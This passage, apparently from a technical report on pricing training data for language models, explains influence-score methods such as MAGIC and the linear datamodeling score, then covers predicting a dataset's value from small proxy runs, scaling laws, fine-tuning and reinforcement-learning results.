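A total can also hide differences within a dataset, a problem that *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) addresses. If half the records help and the other half do equal harm, their scores add up to zero. A buyer who relied on the total would reject the dataset, even though buying it and discarding the harmful half might have been worthwhile.

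Ordinary influence scores are also hard to use for dividing a payment, because the training gradients cancel out at an exact minimum and the scores of all the examples then add up to zero, as 3, 1.5, 0 and −4.5 do in the table. The scores can show which data helped more than the rest, but they do not divide the model's total gain among the examples. In-Run Data Shapley values do divide the gain, at least within one run.

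Many current methods also scale every gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few outliers with very large gradients get the highest scores. This helps find relevant examples, but the scores no longer estimate a change in loss, so their sum does not give a dataset's effect.

A valuer can reduce the error by estimating the effect of all of a dataset's examples together. One method recalculates the Hessian without those examples before estimating how far the parameters would move. In the example, this method gives the correct mean of 9 after removing 2 and 4, and Koh and colleagues found it accurate in most of their experiments. But it requires inverting a new Hessian for every dataset, which takes a lot of computation for a large model even if there are only a few dozen datasets to compare.

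## Testing influence estimates against actual retraining

An influence estimate predicts what would happen if a developer trained without certain data, so researchers test it by removing that data and retraining. They usually do this for many random subsets of the training set and check whether the estimates rank the results correctly. The best current method ranks them almost perfectly for small removals in short training runs, but its scores for individual pieces of data can change completely from one run to the next.

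### The linear datamodeling score

The tester draws a number of random subsets of the training data, all the same size. For each one, the tester adds up influence scores to predict the loss on a test case, then trains a model on the subset and measures the actual loss. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the predictions are no better than guesses. For m subsets without ties,

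$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between subset i's ranks in the two lists. With several test cases, the tester averages their scores.

The model that fits a single number to 2, 4, 6 and 12 is small enough to test by hand. There are six ways to remove two of the values:

| Values removed | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
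| 2 and 4 | +4.5 | +13.5 |
| 2 and 6 | +3.0 | +8.0 |
| 4 and 6 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| 2 and 12 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 and 12 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| 6 and 12 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The two columns are in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the first prediction is only a third of the actual change. A developer could rely on these predictions to decide which values to drop, but a buyer who used them to price 2 and 4 would offer far too little.

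### Separating the method's error from chance

Training a neural network involves chance, unlike fitting an average. Suppose the run without 6 and 12 had, by chance, given −2.0 instead of −4.5. That result would move from sixth place to fourth, and the LDS would fall to 0.83, even though the influence estimates would be as good as before.

Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. If f is the loss after retraining and f̂ is the prediction, then

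$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The difference between an influence estimate and the result of a single retraining run has two parts. The first is the method's error, measured against the average result of many runs on the same data. The second is the variation among those runs, which the choice of data cannot explain.

Testers reduce the second part by training several times on each subset and averaging. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much of it remains. With R runs per subset, the measured correlation is approximately

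$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where ρ is the correlation without training noise and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. They derived this for ordinary correlation, but it is a good approximation for rank correlation too. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a typical λ was 3.43. At that level, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.85 with a single run. An LDS therefore means little without the number of runs behind it.

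Vary and colleagues also found a way to handle the noise with fewer training runs. The tester trains twice on each subset, uses the differences within the pairs to estimate how much of the variation is chance, and corrects for it. In their three experiments, this reproduced the usual five-run score just as accurately with between a fifth and a half of the training runs. A separate correction for the small number of subsets made 32 subsets as informative as 96 on CIFAR-10.

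### MAGIC: differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, holds the randomness in training fixed. Every retraining starts from the same initial parameters and goes through the data in the same order, so the results differ only because of the data removed. MAGIC therefore estimates how one specific model would have turned out without certain examples.

MAGIC calculates influence by treating the whole training run as one long formula and differentiating it. Each training step produces new parameters from the old ones, and the weight of each example in the batch affects the result. MAGIC starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the steps. At each step, it reloads the parameters and the batch, and calculates how the test loss would change if each example had counted slightly more. It then calculates the gradient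 with respect to the parameters before that step. An example's influence is the sum of its effects at all the steps that used it.

Suppose θ starts at 6 and training takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the first on the value 12 and the second on the value 2. The first step moves θ to 6.6 and the second moves it back to 6.14. With a test value of 3, the slope of the test loss at 6.14 is 3.14. The first step moved θ by 0.6, but the second undid a tenth of that, so the influence of 12 is 3.14 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 1.70. TracIn, which ignores later steps, would estimate 1.8. If we leave out the 12 and repeat the second step, the test loss falls by 1.55. The influence MAGIC computes is an exact derivative, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example completely is still an extrapolation.

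For small removals, the extrapolation works very well. Ilyas and Engstrom trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, leaving out a random 1 percent of its 50,000 training images each time. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the best earlier method reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on instruction data, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the changes nearly right, while TRAK and EK-FAC got the order of magnitude wrong.

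Influence estimates become less accurate as more training data is removed, because the loss does not change linearly. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured an LDS of 0.91 for MAGIC on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the images removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. At both removal levels, they measured an LDS above 0.99 for a language model fine-tuned on short stories for only 256 steps.

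The comparison with earlier methods is a little unfair to them. They are designed to predict the average result of many runs, and even a perfect prediction of that average would miss what was specific to the one run in the test. A buyer deciding whether to license a dataset cares about the average, because the training run has not happened yet and nobody knows how its random choices will turn out. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs gives an estimate of this average, but every extra run takes more compute.

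A high LDS in one run does not guarantee stable scores either. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia shapes language models, ran MAGIC ten times and checked each run against retraining on five subsets. Every run had a perfect LDS of 1.00. The study still used several seeds because an earlier pilot had suggested that scores from a single seed could contain noise that such checks do not detect.

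MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the gradient of the result only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. A developer can modify the recipe, or train normally for a few hundred steps and apply MAGIC only to the rest. With the second option, the data from those first steps gets no score.

### Cutting the cost for many test cases

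One backward pass of MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single test image, but their running time hardly rises with the number of test images, while MAGIC needs a new pass for each one.

This may not matter for a buyer with a single target task, because one pass that starts from the averaged test gradient gives every training example's influence on the average loss. The valuer needs the extra passes only to get a separate result for each test case, perhaps to serve buyers who care about different questions.

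Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes for that case. The full results form a table with a row for each test case and a column for each training example, and one pass can measure any weighted sum of the rows. Their methods choose a few such sums and estimate every row from them, at the cost of one additional forward pass through the training calculation for each sum. One method, SPELL, gives every test case similar importance and aims for a high LDS:

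| Backward passes for 500 test cases | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, chosen by SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, chosen by SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beats the alternatives that use the same amount of compute. Measuring 50 of the test cases and estimating the rest from them gives scores of 0.22 and 0.27. But with a tenth of the passes, the score is still less than half of MAGIC's.

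Their other method, MAGE, is designed to recover the numbers in the table. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its overall error was 16 percent, compared with 78 percent for SPELL, yet its LDS was only 0.34. This is because training data affects some test cases far more than others. In a set of 1,000 test images, a quarter accounted for 99 percent of the squared influence. MAGE reconstructs the rows for those images almost exactly but recovers little about the least affected ones. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of accuracy appropriate for data valuation, which is reasonable if the largest effects matter most. A buyer who only wants the effect on the average loss does not need either method.

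### Short windows and full runs

Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run lasted 600 steps. Pretraining a language model takes far more, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested in *MathaMAGICal* whether MAGIC still works for pretraining. They trained small language models (86 million and 152 million parameters) from scratch. Half of the text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", procedures in words, and short pieces of code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that required the reverse order, which they had never seen. The larger model eventually solved all 200.

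MAGIC failed on the full run of the smaller model. As it worked backwards through training, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies the gradient by more than 10⁵⁰, well past the limit of about 10³⁸ for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nearly 45 percent of the scores for blocks of text were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite but not accurate. Their LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and with only 12 subsets per seed, neither was distinguishable from chance.

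The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four saved checkpoints of the larger model, trained each for another 100 steps on new text, and scored only those steps. They repeated each stretch 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1 percent of the blocks. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the stretches and 0.86 in the fourth, which began when the model had just started to solve test problems. A simple dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint never scored above 0.21 in the stretches where they tried it.

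The LDS was much lower for longer training windows of the smaller model. At 256 blocks per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also seemed to lower the LDS, although Lee and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs took 2,000 steps and still scored 0.91, so the estimates do not fail at a fixed number of steps.

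Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They studied related methods that follow an example's effect through later training steps, though they did not test MAGIC itself. These methods treat a curved function as a straight line, which adds a small error at each step, and the errors build up until the end of training. Accuracy fell as the learning rate rose and as more steps remained after the example. With only a few steps left, the scores ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate they tested.

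A second source of error is easier to fix. Like the original In-Run Data Shapley, most of these methods assume plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues wrote a version for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and compared both versions with the effect of actually leaving one example out of one step:

| Model and learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
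| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The figures are rank correlations. Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but at the higher learning rate the scores for Llama were still poor. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates, without retraining, how wrong each example's score is likely to be. In small image classifiers, its ranking of the errors correlated with the true ranking at 0.83 to 0.89, so a valuer might use it to flag scores that are too uncertain to base payment on.

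### Blocks of text and families of data

Even accurate scores may apply only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Across seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. Blocks in the top 5 percent of one run were hardly more likely than other blocks to be in the top 5 percent of another.

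The four families of arithmetic data behaved more consistently. Across runs, worked examples and isolated facts kept appearing at both ends of the ranking. In the four windows, their share of the most helpful 5 percent of blocks was usually about two to three times their share of the data as a whole, and the same was true of the most harmful 5 percent. Their average scores were close to zero and changed sign between windows. The strength of a family's effect on the model therefore carries over from run to run, but a valuer who added up its scores would learn very little about whether it helps.

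To measure whether the families helped, Lee and colleagues deleted them. Starting from the checkpoint at which the larger model solved 17 of the 200 problems, they left out 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest eight times over. They did this with three seeds for each family and for a random selection of blocks:

| Data removed | Problems solved, of 200 | Compared with random removal | Share of most helpful blocks relative to share of data | Share of most harmful blocks relative to share of data |
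|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | −148 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Isolated facts | 126 | −22 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code | 139 | −9 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Procedures in words | 143.7 | −4.3 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Web text | 163 | +15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – | – | – |

Ranking the four arithmetic families by how much deletion harms performance gives the same order as ranking them by their share of helpful blocks. Ranking them by their share of harmful blocks also gives that order, so the agreement does not show that influence scores can tell good data from bad. With only four families, a perfect match would also happen by chance one time in 24.

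The size of the loss from removing worked examples is also hard to interpret. Worked examples are the only family in the same format as the test, and the models could barely do arithmetic in unfamiliar formats, so some of the loss probably comes from never seeing how to lay out an answer. The gain from removing web text is even harder to interpret, because removing it raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 57 percent.

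The smaller model gave similar but weaker results. Removing worked examples again left it unable to solve any problems, while the effect of removing isolated facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Comparison with simpler methods

LDS requires hundreds of training runs, which takes too much compute for large models. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested influence methods on practical tasks in DATE-LM and compared them with simpler tools. They did not test MAGIC.

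One job was choosing pretraining text for a model with a billion parameters. The model averaged 49.8 percent on seven standard tests after training on a random selection. Choosing text by gradient similarity or by BM25, a search formula that matches words, raised the average to 50.3. The best average, 50.6, came from text chosen by a classifier that scores how educational a page is. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 7 percent more than random selection.

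For fine-tuning Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the simpler method again came out ahead:

| How the examples were chosen | General knowledge | School mathematics | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS, a gradient method designed for this job | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

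Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tests. The three random selections differed from each other by up to 1.5 points on general knowledge, so most of the gaps between the gradient methods and the random average are small by comparison. Even so, these results do not show any benefit from using gradients to select data.

Influence methods were also poor at finding unsafe training examples when the data included polite refusals of dangerous requests, because they did not reliably distinguish the two. They were better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training data, for instance replacing Microsoft with Google, so that matching words no longer identified the source. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the 50 examples ranked highest by gradient similarity included 58 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 55 percent for similarity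 between the model's internal representations and 24 percent for BM25. A valuer who wants to know which data is relevant to a task should probably first try the methods that need less computation.

### Paying per item or per dataset

Paying for each document or image would require scores that do not depend on the random seed of a single run. The highest correlation Lee and colleagues found between rankings from two seeds was 0.08. At that level, the usual formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that a valuer would have to average about 46 runs before two such averages had a correlation of 0.8. At the lower end of their range, no realistic number of runs would be enough.

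Averages also leave out how much an example's effect varies between training runs, which a contract might need to address. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. On average they do equal harm. A developer who trains once should remove the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best has more to gain from removing the second. The same applies to helpful data, so a fair payment could depend on whether the developer trains once or keeps the best of many models.

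A score for one particular run makes sense when a developer shares the revenue from a finished model. The run is already fixed, so the valuer cannot search for a more favourable seed without changing the model. But contributors might not accept the result. In a small digit classifier, Panda and colleagues swapped the first two images of the digit 1 and left everything else the same. One of them had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Its owner would earn less only because of how the developer shuffled the data. For now, such payments are also realistic only for short fine-tuning runs, because MAGIC's scores for a full pretraining run could not be trusted.

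Scores for whole datasets can also be unreliable, even though adding up many noisy scores should cancel some of the noise. The average scores of the arithmetic families still changed sign between windows. A high LDS doesn't show that the total for a dataset is accurate either. The usual test removes a random 1 percent of the data, which takes a little from every seller and rarely removes all the examples that teach the same thing. Dropping a seller's dataset removes them together, and added-up scores are least accurate when examples overlap.

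When there are only a few datasets to value, it is safer to delete each one and retrain, as Lee and colleagues did with their five families in 18 runs. Three runs per family were enough to show that the worked examples mattered, but too few to show whether the procedures in words were worth more than randomly chosen blocks. That difference was 4.3 problems, while results from the random deletions alone ranged from 143 to 155. A contract that paid for such data by its measured effect would need either more runs or a rule for differences too small to measure.

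## Predicting a dataset's value from small training runs

Retraining a large language model without each dataset in turn takes too much computation. A developer can instead train small models, called proxy models, on samples of each candidate dataset and use their scores to predict how the full datasets would affect the large model it wants to build, called the target model. The EDVEX market proposed by Jia and colleagues would depend on this method. Small runs are fairly good at picking the better of two datasets but much worse at predicting how many points a dataset will add, which a buyer needs to know to set a price.

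### The trial-run procedure

The valuer draws a random sample from each candidate dataset and trains a proxy model on each sample combined with a sample of the buyer's own data. Another proxy trains on the buyer's sample alone. The valuer scores every proxy on the target task and estimates each dataset's marginal contribution by comparing its proxy's score with that of the buyer-only proxy. If the buyer has a million examples and a seller offers 100,000, a trial might use 10,000 of the buyer's and 1,000 of the seller's to keep the proportions the same.

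*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to save computation: shrinking the model, cutting the training short, or shrinking the model and the data together, which is the usual choice for large language models. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model a tenth of the size trained on a tenth of the text needs about a hundredth of the computation.

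The simplest prediction is that the proxies' ranking will also hold for the target model. To predict an actual score, the valuer repeats the trial at several sizes and fits a curve, called a scaling law. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) it has the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is the computation used in training, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. A sets how far the loss is above L∞, and α sets how quickly it falls as C grows. The valuer estimates L∞, A and α from the small runs, then puts in the target model's C to predict its loss. The same formula works with the number of examples in place of C. To predict accuracy, the valuer fits a second curve that converts loss into accuracy.

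A sample can hide repetition in the full dataset. Suppose a seller builds a dataset of 100,000 records by including each of 1,000 records 100 times. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 630 different records and look fairly varied, but the other 99,000 would add only about 370 new ones. The valuer should therefore remove duplicates from the full dataset before sampling.

### A ranking that reverses

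Suppose a buyer can train on n examples from dataset X or n examples from dataset Y, and the resulting error rates are

$$\text{X: } 0.20 + 0.30\left(\tfrac{n}{1000}\right)^{-0.5} \qquad \text{Y: } 0.10 + 0.45\left(\tfrac{n}{1000}\right)^{-0.5}$$

| Examples | Error with X | Error with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2,250 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.295 | 0.242 |
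| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.145 |

A buyer that tested both datasets with 1,000 examples would choose X, even though Y's error is 8.5 points lower with 100,000 examples. X might contain easy questions that closely resemble the test, while Y might contain more varied questions that take longer to learn from but cover more of the task.

A second trial with 360 examples would reveal the problem, because Y's error falls by 30 points between the two trials and X's by only 20. If the buyer knows that the exponent is −0.5, two results are enough to find each curve and correctly predict both errors at 100,000 examples.

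Real results are noisy, however, and extrapolation magnifies the noise. Suppose that in the trial with 1,000 examples, X's error came out 2 points too low by chance and Y's 2 points too high. The fitted curves would then predict errors of 0.183 for X and 0.192 for Y, and the buyer would choose X instead of Y. Each 2-point deviation would have grown to 4.7 points in the predictions. In practice the buyer also has to estimate the exponent, and according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, uncertainty about it matters more the further the target is from the trials.

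### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small runs predict the ranking of 25 collections of pretraining text. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on each collection, with three random seeds. They treated the ranking at the largest size, based on average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, as the true one.

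Training runs with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better collection in about 80 percent of pairs, whereas guessing would be right in 50 percent. Each small run took about 2 percent of the computation of a full-sized run. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions were wrong. Many of those mistakes probably mattered little, because small runs are most likely to misrank collections that are almost equally good.

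Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of curve fitting, and none led to better decisions than ranking the collections at one size with the same amount of computation. A ranking at one size can't predict a reversal like that of X and Y, so its good results suggest that reversals were fairly rare. But the measured trends crossed often, and it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

The computation needed to choose well between collections depends heavily on the task. Very small models were enough to rank the collections on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guesses until the runs were almost as large as the target run. Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, often helped. On two programming tests that small models nearly always fail,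 it raised the share of correct choices between collections from around half to 80 percent. It made no such difference on two mathematics tests.

Part of the reason is noise in the tests. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of scores between models by the amount a single model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Across tests, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct choices, while neither the spread nor the fluctuation alone predicted that share well. On a harder set of science questions, the accuracy of a model with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. A buyer comparing datasets on one checkpoint each could easily mistake a difference of that size for a real difference between the datasets. Averaging several checkpoints requires no extra training, and Heineman and colleagues found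 that it consistently improved predictions.

### Learning rates that change the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every collection at a given size. Wang and colleagues object to fixed settings because developers tune a large model's settings to its data, so the better dataset is the one that produces the better model after tuning. A small run with fixed settings may favour whichever dataset happens to suit those settings.

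A small change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better in a small training run. One experiment compared DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a version that had more of the repetitive pages removed. A model with 125 million parameters did better when trained on the original at one common learning rate, but better on the filtered version at a slightly higher rate. The ranking reversed on both the loss and the average score across five benchmarks.

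A single training step shows why. If the step uses dataset D, the test loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,b, \qquad a = g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_D, \quad b = g_D^{\top} H_{\text{test}}\, g_D$$

The first term is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, as before, and the second corrects for how sharply the test loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset P has a = 1 and b = 10, while dataset Q has a = 0.8 and b = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, P lowers the loss by 0.0095 and Q by 0.0078. With a rate of 0.1, P lowers it by 0.05 and Q by 0.06. The ranking flips where the two changes are equal, at

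$$\eta = \frac{2\,(a_P - a_Q)}{b_P - b_Q} \approx 0.067$$

Below that rate, the first term determines the ranking, and the closer the two values of a are, the smaller the rate has to be.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, or roughly 0.00001 to 0.000001 for language models. The derivation explains why the ranking becomes stable, but it doesn't prove that the same ranking holds for a large, well-tuned model. They argue that it does because the quantity *a* measures how similar the training data is to the test data as the network represents them, and the same datasets tend to be most similar in small and large networks. They prove a version of this claim for random-feature networks, which are simplified networks where only the last layer learns.

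The experiments are stronger evidence. They compared 23 versions of pretraining data that differed in sources, quality filters and deduplication, and took more than 20,000 training runs. Most of the computation probably went into the target models, because each one needed its own search over learning rate, batch size and weight decay. At standard learning rates, three kinds of proxy model with 70 to 125 million parameters produced rankings that had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from tuned 774-million-parameter models. At tiny learning rates, all three correlations rose above 0.92. For a 1-billion-parameter target, a 125-million-parameter proxy reached a correlation above 0.95.

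Tiny learning rates also made the results less sensitive to the random seed, and the rankings settled early in training. One proxy reached a correlation above 0.95 after about 27 percent of its training steps. In these tests, the method was accurate and took little compute. But no target model had more than about 1 billion parameters, and every model saw each piece of text only once. Commercial language models are far larger, and developers short of good data often repeat it.

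The remedy has a drawback for anyone who wants to set a price. A model trained with a tiny learning rate learns very little, so it scores far worse than a properly trained model of the same size. The valuer can use these scores to rank datasets, but can't fit a scaling law to them to predict the target model's score.

### Predicting the size of a gain

The curves in *DataDecide* show how hard it is to predict a score. The five better versions of the curves missed the accuracy of the largest models by 2.6 to 3.2 points on average, and the other three by 17 to 65 points. This was an easy test because the valuer could use every model size except the largest. The second-largest model used 43 percent of the largest model's computation, so the curves only had to extrapolate to a little over twice the computation. Chance accounts for some of the error, since repeated runs of the largest model could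 vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

A forecast error of 3 points might not change which dataset a buyer picks, but it can greatly change the price. In the logistics company example, the shops' counts raised accuracy by 3 points, worth $3,000. A buyer would value the counts at nothing if the forecast were 3 points too low, and at $6,000 if it were 3 points too high.

The error in a dataset's estimated gain can be smaller than the error in the predicted scores. If the valuer predicts the target model's score with and without the dataset, and both predictions are 3 points too high, the difference between them is still right. The errors cancel only if they are similar. If a buyer that already has a full-sized model uses its real score as the baseline, the estimated gain includes the whole error in the predicted score with the dataset.

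Scaling laws fitted to small models predict much better when those models are carefully tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they got no usable law. With 256 combinations, the prediction was accurate. These small runs take little computation compared with larger ones, since one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But a valuer would have to repeat the search for every candidate dataset.

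Even then, predictions far beyond the small runs were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of their results and found that the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. At a large enough scale, which dataset looks better depends on the floor, as it does for X and Y. They also warn that their method is meant for comparing model designs on fixed data. Models trained on the same data with the same loss have about the same abilities, so a lower loss reliably means a better model. This no longer holds when the data changes, so an accurate forecast of the loss may be a poor guide to the score on the buyer's task.

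Some recent forecasts across larger gaps in scale are much more accurate. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters on new mixtures of text with an average error of 0.15 percent. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used results from models with 122 million parameters to choose the proportions of seven kinds of text for a model with 1 billion. That model did as well as one trained on proportions from a law fitted partly to billion-parameter runs. Both papers dealt with new proportions of sources that the small runs had already used. A fitted law contains no information about a new seller's dataset, so the valuer has to run new trials before using the law to value it.

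Other forecasts are rougher. A law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, predicted losses for models with up to 600 million. Its typical error was about 8 percent. That may be accurate enough to decide roughly how much more text to collect, one of the uses the paper suggests, but it is too coarse for most comparisons between datasets. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the best and worst of six versions of a web collection differed by a little over 0.2 in loss, or about 7 percent if the loss was around 3. For accuracy, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 points for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used in the fit. These forecasts extrapolate further than the *DataDecide* test with a similar error, but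 that error would still be as large as the logistics company's entire gain.

### Fine-tuning

Many datasets for sale are meant for post-training, where the question is how much more an existing model can learn. Rankings from small models often carry over to larger ones here too. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven ways of selecting examples from one pool, first on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then on one with 7 billion. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. The gaps between selections were less consistent. One selection was 5.9 points behind the best on the small model but only 0.2 points behind on the larger one.

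The clearest example comes from Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, who trained six sizes of the Qwen3 model to call outside programs with the right inputs. They used three public datasets, xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive, and tested every model on held-out examples from all three. The table gives the change in accuracy on the xLAM test, in percentage points, compared with the same model before training:

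| Training data and method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM, fine-tuning | +19.6 | +19.1 | +11.4 | +12.4 | +11.9 | +10.4 |
| ToolACE, fine-tuning | −1.0 | +5.7 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Glaive, fine-tuning | −20.5 | −24.6 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| ToolACE, reinforcement learning | −19.2 | +5.4 | −35.2 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −21.3 |

With fine-tuning, the three datasets rank in the same order at all six model sizes, so a buyer could have picked the right one by testing only the smallest model. But a buyer that also set its price that way would value xLAM at nearly twice what it adds to the largest model, partly because the smallest model started at 66.0 percent and the largest at 78.3. The buyer would also conclude that Glaive does serious harm, when it has little effect on the largest model and may help. The largest model gained 2.2 points with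 Glaive, which could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions.

A buyer can avoid extrapolating from one model to another by briefly training the target model itself. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains it for 100 steps and records measurements such as how steadily the loss falls and how large the gradients are. A second model, trained on the results of past fine-tuning runs, predicts the final score from these measurements and from statistics about the dataset, such as its share of near-duplicates. On 370 new runs of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the typical error was 1.47 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The error was 2.11 points for a method that used the scores of small proxy models and 7.43 points for a straight line drawn from the first 100 steps.

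These predictions are accurate enough to use in a negotiation, but they need a long history of finished runs of the same model. Luo and colleagues had more than 1,300. For a Llama 3 model with 400 runs, the error rose to 5.02 points. The runs differed in their training settings as well as their data, so some of the method's success may come from detecting bad settings. A marketplace that fine-tunes the same few models for many customers could build up such a history, but a buyer with a newly released model would have to start a new one.

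### Reinforcement learning

The last row of the table shows that small runs can be a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on ToolACE raised the xLAM score at three model sizes and lowered it sharply at the other three, with no obvious pattern. A buyer that tested the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models would expect a small gain at 32 billion, where the score fell by 21 points. Results for the other two datasets changed much more smoothly with model size, so the problem may lie in how ToolACE interacts with the reward. The trial should at least use the same training method as the final run, because the ranking of datasets can depend on it. Glaive was the worst of the three for fine-tuning at every size, but with reinforcement learning it beat ToolACE at four of the six.

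Small models may also learn too little from reinforcement learning for their scores to show differences between datasets. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six mathematics datasets, including one they had built. Average scores varied across datasets with a standard deviation of only 0.59 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 2.17 for one with 8 billion. Their own dataset ranked first on both models, but DeepMath-103K ranked second on the smaller model and DAPO ranked second on the larger one. The score differences on the smaller model are small enough that they could easily be noise.

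*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to the first 8,000 GPU hours of a reinforcement-learning run on an 8-billion-parameter model and uses it to predict the next 8,000. This helps a developer decide whether to let a run continue, but it is an expensive way to compare datasets because the buyer would have to pay for half of a full run on each one. Testing ten datasets would take as much computation as five full runs.

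## Matching datasets to a task

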